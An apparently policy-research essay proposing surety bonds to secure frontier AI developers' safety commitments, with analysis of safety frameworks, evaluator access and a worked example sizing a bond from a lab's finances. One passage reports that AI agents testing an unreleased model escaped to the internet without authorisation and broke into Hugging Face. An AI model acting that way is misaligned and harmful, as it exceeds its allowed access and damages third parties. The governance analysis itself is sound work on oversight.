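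The industry's explanation is that small firms specialise in running old wells cheaply. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production, which gives this some support. However, specialisation does not explain why buyers were slower to plug wells that had already stopped producing. The researchers allowed for differences in age, depth, output and likely plugging cost, but sellers may still have known about problems missing from the records. The study is only indirect evidence about bonds, because it measures the effect of sales rather than of a change in bonding rules.

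The bonds in force seem to have been too small to prevent this kind of sale. In the Resources Radio interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage said that a bond of $5,000 to $10,000 would generally not ensure that an operator plugged a well if the work cost $50,000. Armitage recommends adequate assurance from the start of a well's life, when the operator still has years of revenue ahead to pay for it. A buyer too financially weak to get a bond for the full plugging cost could not then take over the well, as with coal permits.

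## Which AI safety commitments could be bonded

To be bonded, an AI safety commitment would have to stay fixed long enough for someone to tell whether the developer has broken it. A coal regulator approves the reclamation plan before it accepts a bond, and a surety reviews the drawings before it guarantees the construction of a hospital wing. Frontier developers, however, write their own safety frameworks and can revise them when they choose.

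### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Most of its firm commitments are procedural. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them, and to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

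Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its current ones, known as ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous requests and security controls that make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model must have them during development too. OpenAI also said it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law.

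Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google deploys a model broadly. Google says its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

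### How the promises have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now promises to delay in only two situations:

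- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against promising to pause unilaterally, but it also means that nobody can tell whether Anthropic has broken its promise without knowing what its rivals are about to build.

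OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI argued that a rival's release could change the risks its own safeguards had to address, and promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly.

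Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework without a press release, unlike every earlier version, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That commentary described the new version as an improvement, partly because of a stricter security level, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement. Google has also published safety documents late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said it waited because the first release was experimental.

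### What the law already enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of each new frontier model's catastrophic risks by the time they release it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

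These laws do not necessarily cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI addresses them in its governance framework. A developer could weaken a promise in its main policy without breaking California law if that promise was never in its compliance framework. The law also lets developers decide whether to promise a pause at all.

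### Four features of a bondable promise

The obligations that regulators and owners bond most easily share four features. An inspector can see a breach, such as an ungraded slope. An estimator can price the remaining work, and another contractor can finish it. The duty also ends at some point, and the obligee then releases the bond. Bonds work badly when even one of these features is missing, as with polluted mine water that may need treatment forever.

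| Promise | Can an outsider see a breach? | Can anyone price the remaining work? | Can someone else finish it? | Does the duty end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluations before release | Yes, from the dates, though quality is harder to judge | Roughly, as the cost of testing | Partly, with access to the model | Yes, for each model |
| Keep a security standard | Only from inside the company | Roughly, for each year | Partly, but nobody can recover stolen weights | Not while the weights are worth stealing |
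| Pause at a capability threshold | Only if the threshold is clear | No, since the duty is to stop work | No | Only if the promise sets a date or a test |
| Spend a stated sum on safety research | Yes, from audited accounts | Yes, it is the unspent sum | Yes | Yes |
| Secure or preserve the weights if the company closes | Yes, if a custodian must confirm receipt | Roughly | Yes | Yes if the custodian may eventually delete them |

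**Publishing evaluations.** Release and publication dates are public, so a late evaluation report is easy to prove once the bond defines a release. If the bond exempted experimental releases, Google would have had a defence for its late model card. The bond would also have to allow for small breaches. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and few people would want a developer to forfeit a large bond over three days. But Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, and a deadline is hard to enforce if the developer can extend it on its own.

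A bond could cover a missing report more easily than a weak one. METR, an evaluation group, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers AI automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it (METR 2026). If the developer gave an outside evaluator access to the model, the evaluator could run the missing tests, much as a replacement contractor finishes a building.

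**Keeping a security standard.** A developer can fail to maintain its security for months before anyone outside notices, and sometimes the first sign is a theft. The developer can also change the standard. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security standard must stop, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The exclusion may have been reasonable, but a surety would need to know which version of the standard it was guaranteeing.

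**Spending on research.** In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a safety team over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received that much. If a bond had backed the pledge, an obligee could have used the money to buy computing time for other safety researchers. Spending on research does not make any particular model safe to release, but this promise has all four features, provided the contract defines safety research tightly enough to stop a company relabelling ordinary product work.

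A research goal with a deadline can be more informative than a sum of money. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal had a deadline and a test, so a bond could secure it if someone other than Anthropic judged the result. However, Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public goals, not hard commitments.

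### A threshold in dispute

Many people who worry about AI care most about the promise to pause at a capability threshold, and Anthropic's record suggests that this promise would be among the hardest to bond. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research. The company's models cross this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

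Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that existed a week after the July revision. METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

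METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. If a bond's payout depended on whether the rate had doubled, the bond would pay out at one end of that range but not at the other.

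On 9 November Anthropic said in a system card that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

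A surety would have to know which statement triggered the duty to pause. In the Florida bridge case, the court required a declaration of default to be "clear, direct, and unequivocal". A developer's own announcement that it had crossed a threshold would meet that standard, but a finding that it had plausibly done so would not. However, if the announcement obliged the developer to stop work or lose a bond, the developer would have a reason to delay it.

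Even if everyone agreed that a threshold had been crossed, Anthropic's present policy might not oblige it to pause. The obligation would apply only if Anthropic had a clear lead or strong evidence about its competitors' safety measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions suggest that a developer may delay even without a financial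 penalty for going ahead, but they don't commit the company to doing so again.

Anthropic's experimental waiting period would be easier to bond. After the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. An inspector with access to the company's logs could check both dates, and the duty ends after two weeks. The parties would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier.

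### After an unsafe release

When a builder defaults, the surety can hire another contractor to finish the work, but there may be nothing to complete when an AI developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it and add the missing safeguards, but a surety could not easily do this in its place. Once the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it. In either case, contractors could not bid on repairing the harm already done, because there is no plan or specification for that work.

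Harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026, during a security test of an unreleased OpenAI model, AI agents regained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, counts more than 17,000 actions in the attack. A bond guaranteeing that a company publishes evaluations before release would not have covered the attack. Hugging Face could claim for its losses, but OpenAI had left no unfinished work for another company to take over.

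An ordinary performance bond would suit such cases poorly because it pays the obligee's loss. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, the state has no measurable loss and the surety owes nothing, even though the developer took the risk the promise was meant to prevent. If skipping the test leads to a catastrophe, the loss may far exceed any penal sum.

An AI safety bond would therefore have to serve one of two other purposes. It could deter breaches by taking a fixed sum from the developer for a breach, even if no harm follows, or it could compensate victims after harm, even if no one has proved a breach. A fixed forfeit would probably need to be authorized by statute, because contract law limits penalties.

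Coal regulators can often use one bond both to cover the public's costs if a mine is abandoned and to deter the company from abandoning it, because those costs are close to what the company would save. An AI developer that skips a safeguard gains time, revenue or a lead over its rivals, and the size of that gain is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do.

### Closing down a developer

An AI company, like a reactor owner, could leave hazards behind when it closes. A failed developer would still hold the weights of dangerous models, and possibly customers' data and systems that are still running. Someone would have to shut down the systems and guard the weights against theft until they were deleted or placed in secure storage.

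These duties fit the four-feature test well. A custodian can confirm that it has received the weights. The main costs are storage, security staff and a secure building, and a specialist firm or a government laboratory could do the work. Deleting the weights would end the duty. A trust fund like the ones reactor owners have would suit the task, and the developer could pay into it while it still had revenue.

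The comparison is weaker when the custodian must preserve the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least the lifetime of the company. That promise may end with the company, which is when a custodian would need to take over. Keeping the weights longer would help researchers who want to study old models, but it would also prolong the risk of theft, and the fund would have to pay for storage the whole time.

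Nobody wants to buy a contaminated reactor building, but a bankrupt AI developer's model weights might be its most valuable asset. Creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have weaker security or none of the original safeguards. Money in a trust could pay a custodian but would not give the custodian any right to stop the sale. The developer would have to agree in advance to limits on transferring the weights, and a bankruptcy court might still have to decide whether those limits bound the developer's creditors.

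A closing-down fund would cover only a narrow set of duties. It could deal with the weights a company still controls, but not with stolen copies, published weights or harm that a model caused while the company was in business.

### The nearest published proposals

The catastrophe bonds proposed in AI Frontiers and the mutual insurer proposed by Dattani and colleagues would both pay out for losses. The mutual would also enforce standards among its members.

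Cristian Trout, who also worked on the mutual proposal, had earlier used nuclear accident insurance as a model. US reactor owners must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the owners contribute to a second layer of coverage. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making frontier developers alone liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic harm from their models, even if they were careful. They would have to insure that liability. Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. In a companion paper, Trout suggests that the government insure losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to experts' estimates of its risk.

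A limit on liability would meet resistance. Amodei argues that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with the regulation should not shield a company from claims. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Trout's plan would make some claims easier to win, because victims would not have to prove carelessness, but it would leave them with less if their losses exceeded the limit.

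Fine-insured bounties, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, come closer to securing conduct. The law sets a fine for a violation, and whoever proves the violation receives the fine. Anyone who might commit the violation must hold insurance that would pay it. If a frontier developer skipped a promised evaluation, an employee who proved it could collect from the developer's insurer. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect the developer beforehand.

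The bounty would raise the chance of detection, so a smaller sum could deter the same breach. It could also reward people for leaking trade secrets or bringing weak claims. If the insurer could not recover the fine, the developer would pay only higher premiums, whereas a surety can demand its money back from the principal.

| Proposal | Who pays | On what event | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
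| AI catastrophe bond | Investors, in return for annual payments from developers | A defined disaster | Covers loss |
| Mutual insurer | A fund owned by the developers | An insured loss | Covers loss, with standards for members |
| Trout's liability and insurance | The developer and its insurer, up to a limit | Catastrophic harm from a model | Covers loss, with monitoring by insurers |
| Fine-insured bounty | The developer's insurer | Proof of a violation | Secures conduct |
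| AI safety bond | The developer, directly or by repaying a surety | Breach of a stated commitment | Secures conduct |

Bonds could complement insurance by penalising a company that breaks a safety commitment, even if no accident results. Insurance could still pay the victims of accidents in which the company broke no commitment. Both need someone who can find out what happened inside the company.

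### Who could inspect a developer

Until recently, outside evaluators had little independence. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the test. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

Access has improved since then. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential details. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work at OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though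 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what an inspector could do. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team learned enough to disagree publicly with Anthropic about a threshold, which no outsider could have done convincingly from published documents.

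The redactions would be a serious obstacle to a bond claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but a surety will not pay a large claim on evidence it cannot see. The bond could let the obligee, the surety and a court see the full report in confidence.

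An inspector must also be independent of the principal. Anthropic's policy bars its outside reviewers from holding a financial interest in the company and rules out teams that depend entirely on work for AI developers. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. It may do excellent technical work, but a developer's business partner would be a poor choice to decide whether the developer loses its bond.

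METR might not want that job either. It relies on developers' employees to speak openly, and they might say less if an interview could cost their company a large sum. An evaluator could instead report facts to a public regulator, which would decide whether a breach had occurred and give the developer a right of appeal. To limit moral hazard, the regulator should not keep the forfeited money.

For now, the developers grant this access voluntarily. Anthropic's announcement and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) both cite a White House accord that encourages outside evaluation, and Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Until a law requires them, a bond could treat withdrawing an evaluator's access as a breach in itself. The nuclear rules already take a similar approach when a surety bond is about to lapse without a replacement.

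## Sizing and securing an AI safety bond: a worked example

Suppose a frontier developer promises not to release a covered model until a named outside evaluator has reported on it. The developer is hypothetical, but its finances are Anthropic's published figures, so the sums are realistic. A public regulator is the obligee.

The bond covers any model more capable than those the evaluator has already reported on. It defines a release as any access for people outside the company, including experimental access, which Google treated as an exception when it published a model card late. The developer promises only to wait for the evaluator's report before release, so the report need not be favourable. The evaluator has 60 days to finish once it can use the model. If it misses the deadline through its own fault, the developer may release the model without penalty.

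Anthropic might agree to a promise of this kind without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering documents to mean that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down in other ways only if the whole industry does.

### The gain from releasing 60 days early

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about $185 million a day, or $11.1 billion in 60 days. Existing models would bring in most of this money anyway, so the gain from an early release is only the extra revenue from the new model, minus the cost of the computing power behind it. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), which left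 about 52 cents of each dollar of revenue after computing costs.

If the new model raises revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it 60 days early brings in $1.11 billion, of which the developer keeps about $573 million. To deter the breach, the bond multiplied by the chance of detecting the breach and collecting must be at least $573 million. The bond must therefore be at least $637 million if that chance is 90 per cent, and $1.91 billion if it is 30 per cent.

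The 10 per cent is a guess. The table also shows a model that adds 2 per cent to revenue, and one that accounts for all of Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Gain over 60 days | Bond at 90 per cent | Bond at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $115 million | $127 million | $382 million |
| 10 per cent | $573 million | $637 million | $1.91 billion |
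| All of the quarter's growth | $1.82 billion | $2.02 billion | $6.07 billion |

Changing the chance of collection triples the bond, while changing the revenue estimate multiplies it by 16. The regulator can influence the chance of collection. Release dates are public, so it would rarely miss a breach, and a 90 per cent chance is plausible if it reliably collects. The revenue estimate is harder to improve because the developer knows far more than the regulator about what a new model will earn.

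Even the highest figure in the table could be too low, because customers who switch to the developer during those 60 days may stay for years. A rise in the share price could be worth even more. The November share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). If an early release raised that value by 1 per cent, shareholders would gain $15 billion, and the bond would have to be $16.7 billion even at a 90 per cent chance of collection.

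A lower figure is also defensible. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after buying $5 billion of short-term computing power. On that measure, the quarter's growth added nothing to profit. Some customers would also have waited 60 days and bought the new model then.

A bond of about $640 million could therefore deter a developer from releasing early to gain two months of sales, but it would do little to deter one that expected the early release to decide which company leads the industry. The rest of the example uses $640 million.

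### The cost of the missing evaluation

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. If each person costs $500,000 a year, that is about $270,000 of labour. An evaluation with four times the staff and $4 million of computing power would cost about $5 million.

The deterrent bond is more than 120 times that amount. A $5 million bond would pay for the missing evaluation, but a developer could treat it as a small fee for an early release worth $573 million. For the Kansas coal mine, by contrast, one sum could pay for the work and, if collection was certain, deter the company.

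The bond therefore has to set a fixed sum to be forfeited for the breach. About $5 million of that sum would pay for the evaluation, and the rest should go to a fund the regulator does not control.

Taking all $640 million for a release one day early would be excessive, and a regulator might refuse to do it. The bond's terms could instead require the developer to forfeit one-sixtieth of it, about $10.7 million, for each day the model is available before the report. A developer that released three days early would lose $32 million. After 60 days it would have lost the whole sum, and would have to withdraw the model or post a new bond. Without that rule, the developer could keep selling the model indefinitely at no further cost.

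### Applying the coal self-bond tests

The cheapest security would be the developer's own promise to pay. The self-bond tests that OSMRE adopted in 1983 offer one way to judge whether to accept it.

The first route requires a rating of A or higher from Moody's or Standard and Poor's. Anthropic does not qualify, because neither agency had rated it by 23 November. Bond fund managers expected a rating in the BB range, which is below investment grade. KBRA, a smaller agency, rated the company BB+ in June, five steps below A, according to Xu (2026) in the Chinese-language report *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. That rating is weak evidence of the company's condition, because KBRA had limited information and used a risk score in place of a full financial model.

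The other two routes depend on the accounts. *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Financials Overview*, a data page from StockAnalysis, lists $131.7 billion of cash and investments and $109.6 billion of debt at the end of June. For the same date, Dong (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”*, gives only $6.2 billion of debt, all of it convertible notes owed to Amazon, and Xu reports none. The debt figures probably differ because they treat convertible notes differently. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and their value rises with the share price.

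The choice determines whether Anthropic passes the main ratio, which allows liabilities of up to 2.5 times net worth. The table is a rough version of the test because it leaves out the company's other assets and liabilities. Its second row adds the proceeds of the November offering. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or $79.4 billion before fees.

| What the calculation counts | Liabilities | Net worth | Ratio | Result |
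|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed debt, end of June | $109.6 billion | $22.0 billion | 5.0 | Fail |
| The same debt, after the share offering | $109.6 billion | $101.4 billion | 1.1 | Pass |
| Only the notes owed to Amazon, end of June | $6.2 billion | $125.5 billion | 0.05 | Pass |

Anthropic probably passes the remaining tests. It only just meets the requirement for five years in business. It spent $595 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the year to June, so if most of that spending was in the United States, it has far more than the $20 million of US fixed assets the third route requires. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to meet the second ratio if it owed less than about $102 billion due within a year. At the lowest net worth in the table, it could self-bond up to $5.5 billion.

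Passing the tests would show that Anthropic could pay $640 million today, which is already clear from the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had in September, before the share offering. But the tests leave out most of what it has promised to pay later. Its final prospectus lists $900.9 billion of commitments, mainly for computing power. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. About $186 billion of the commitments come from contracts with conditions or termination rights. The rest could exhaust the company's cash if its revenue stopped growing.

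Failing would be equally hard to interpret. On the first calculation in the table, Anthropic fails because its success made the notes more valuable. It would pass if the holders exchanged the notes for shares, even if its earnings had not changed.

The regulator should therefore refuse a self-bond even from a developer this rich. If it waited until the developer's accounts showed trouble, it could act too late. Arch filed for bankruptcy four months after Wyoming reapproved its self-bonding. A self-bond would also leave the money with the developer during any dispute over whether it had broken its promise.

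### What each form of security would cost

Cash in a trust costs the developer what it costs to raise, less what it earns there. Xu reports that investors earned about 8.5 per cent on the part of a chip financing deal that exposed them directly to Anthropic. If the developer raises cash at that rate and the trust holds government securities that pay 4 per cent, the net cost is about 4.5 per cent of the bond each year.

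The nearest guide to the price of a letter of credit is Anthropic's $15 billion credit line. Dong reports that borrowing on it would cost 0.75 percentage points above a base rate if the company had an A rating, and 1.25 points above at the lowest investment grade. A bank issuing a letter of credit might charge a similar margin, or more for a company rated BB. The bank might also demand cash collateral, as banks usually do in construction.

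No market rate exists for a surety bond of this kind. Texas oil operators typically paid 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond amount each year, which gives a starting point for an estimate.

| Security for $640 million | Assumed yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | 4.5 per cent | $29 million |
| Letter of credit without collateral | 1.25 per cent | $8 million |
| Letter of credit with full cash collateral | 5.75 per cent | $37 million |
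| Surety bond without collateral | 1 to 2.5 per cent | $6 million to $16 million |

The common objection that bonds tie up capital a company could put to better use is weak for this developer, because even $29 million is less than four hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The objection would be stronger for a much larger bond. At $16.7 billion, cash in trust would cost about $750 million a year, and the developer could fairly say that the money would otherwise pay for research, including safety research.

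Smaller developers have a stronger objection to the bond, because the bond requirement in Texas drove out many small oil firms, some of which may have been careful. Sizing the bond by revenue would reduce the burden on them. A developer with $500 million of annual revenue, the threshold in California's law, would need a bond of only about $4.7 million on the same assumptions. The regulator could set a floor of $5 million so that every bond would at least pay for the missing evaluation. If a surety charged this developer 10 per cent a year because its finances were weak, the annual premium on a $5 million bond would be $500,000.

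The smaller company's bond is so small because the company would gain less from breaking its promise, not because its model is judged less dangerous. But a start-up with little revenue may gain mainly from a higher share price in its next funding round, which the revenue formula would not count.

Finding an evaluator could be harder for a small developer than paying the premium. Few organisations can test frontier models, and they may give priority to the largest developers. If no evaluator accepted a small developer's model within 30 days, the regulator should have to appoint one. Otherwise the bond could keep the model off the market for reasons unrelated to safety.

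### Whether one surety could carry it

If the Treasury's 10 per cent limit applied, a surety would need $6.4 billion of capital and surplus to write the $640 million bond alone. The $6.07 billion bond at the upper end of the range would require $60.7 billion.

Travelers, one of the largest US insurers, has about $31.1 billion of surplus across the group, according to Insurer Brain, a secondary source. Ten per cent of that is $3.1 billion, but the Treasury applies its limit to each insurer separately, so the limit for any single company in the group is lower. Travelers' *Quarterly Statement* (2026), for example, covers only Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America. A few very large insurers may be able to write a $640 million bond, but the highest estimate is too large even for the combined group.

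Several sureties could share the bond. Eight companies with Skyward's $87.2 million limit could cover $640 million, as could one large surety with reinsurance for the amount above its own limit. The U.S. Treasury's *List of Admitted Reinsurers* (2026) gives 10 per cent of each listed company's surplus, which would help a regulator judge how much of that excess each reinsurer could take.

A surety with the legal capacity to write the bond might still not want the business. US sureties lost about $745 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Baldwin Group, and a single forfeited AI bond could nearly double that quarter's losses. A company with Anthropic's cash could easily repay the surety, so the surety's main worry would be a developer that broke its promise while running out of money.

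Construction sureties ask a firm's owners to sign a personal indemnity. Public shareholders would not sign one, but a small group can control a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Even a modest indemnity from the people with that control would make releasing a model early costly to them personally. They would have good reason to refuse to sign if employees could trigger the loss without their knowledge.

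### A downturn that hits developers and guarantors together

A slump could hit AI developers and their guarantors at the same time, as happens with coal mines and their bond pools. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week in November 2026, though prices later partly recovered. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 per cent on 20 November, just after their debut.

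The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published six days later, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another, and that several weaknesses could surface at once.

Anthropic's chip purchases are an example of circular financing. Broadcom makes the chips. A separate entity borrows money to buy them and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Dong reports that the first such deal was worth $35 billion and that Broadcom had begun another for $63 billion. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose chip sales and have to honour these guarantees at the same time. Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $77 billion more through convertible notes.

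Under the coal rules, a regulator could accept any of these companies as guarantor of an AI safety bond if it passed the financial tests. But each would be exposed to the developer's failure through its own loans, sales or guarantees, so the bond's terms should exclude guarantors that own part of the developer, lend to it or supply it.

That exclusion would also cover some banks. Morgan Stanley leads Anthropic's credit line and helped manage its share offering, so it should not issue the letter of credit. A large bank could probably still pay $640 million in a downturn, but there is little reason to add another financial tie to Anthropic when other banks could issue the letter.

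Insurers are less exposed to this danger, but they still face some risk. The Bank of England expects large technology companies' AI-related bonds to make up around 8 per cent of this year's investment-grade corporate issuance. If a surety had bought new bonds in that proportion and the AI-related ones lost a fifth of their value, it would lose 1.6 per cent of those investments. A sound surety could survive that loss, but it might also have guaranteed contractors building data centres, some of which could default if their customers cancelled projects.

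The November fall did not significantly affect broader financial markets, according to the Bank. The episode is therefore good evidence that AI companies' shares fall together, but we can infer little from it about how sureties would fare in a longer slump.

Splitting the security would reduce the risk. The developer could put $160 million, a quarter of the total, in a trust that holds only short-term government debt, and cover the other $480 million with a surety bond. At the rates above, this would cost $12 million to $19 million a year. The cash would pay for the first 15 days of an early release, so the regulator would need to claim on the surety only if the release lasted longer.

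A surety's AI safety bonds should total no more than 10 per cent of its surplus. If only individual bonds were limited, one surety could still guarantee every developer, much as one insurer came to back two-thirds of West Virginia's coal bonds.

### Keeping the bond in force

The table sets out the main terms of the bond and the failure behind each one.

| Term | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The regulator recalculates the sum within 30 days of each quarter's accounts and before each covered release. The developer cannot release until it has paid any increase. | Utah asked a mine operator for more money only after it had gone bankrupt, and never received it. |
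| The sum does not fall with revenue unless the developer can show a year's worth of cash. | Nuclear owners contributed less while markets rose, and 27 reactors had shortfalls after the 2008 crash. |
| No subsidiary, owner, lender or supplier may act as guarantor. | Subsidiaries of Arch and Peabody guaranteed self-bonds while their parents weakened. |
| A revised safety framework leaves the old bond in force until the regulator approves a replacement. | Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. |
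| The regulator, the surety and any court can read the evaluator's full report in confidence. | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a public report. |
| The regulator reviews each stage of return on a fixed date, without waiting for an application. | Coal operators have no deadline to apply for release, and hundreds of idle mines remain unreclaimed. |
| The regulator collects within 30 days of a reported breach or publishes its reasons for not doing so. | ERP received 41 orders to show why it should keep its permits, and still held more than 100 when it abandoned its mines. |

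The first term needs to be much stricter than in coal, where some regulators review bonds every two and a half years. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). On the assumptions used here, a bond based on that quarter's accounts would have been $180 million, or 28 per cent of the sum needed by the third quarter. The regulator also has more leverage than in coal. A struggling mine may close if the regulator demands a larger bond, but a developer with a finished model has a strong incentive to pay so that it can release the model.

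The bond does not shrink when the developer's revenue falls, even though a company in a slump will want its money back. A company short of cash may be the most tempted to release a model early, and a bond that shrank with revenue would offer the least protection at that point.

The bond freezes only the developer's promise to wait for the evaluator, so the developer can still revise everything else in its framework. It can also ask the regulator to accept a better version of the promise, and the old bond ends when the new one takes effect.

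The regulator would return the bond in three stages. It would return 60 per cent, or $384 million, once the evaluator had reported and the developer had waited for the report. It would return another $192 million 90 days after the model's release, if the evaluator confirmed that the public version was the one it had tested. It would hold the last $64 million for a year, in case someone discovered that the developer had withheld information from the evaluator. A developer that released models frequently could transfer each returned amount to the bond for its next model.

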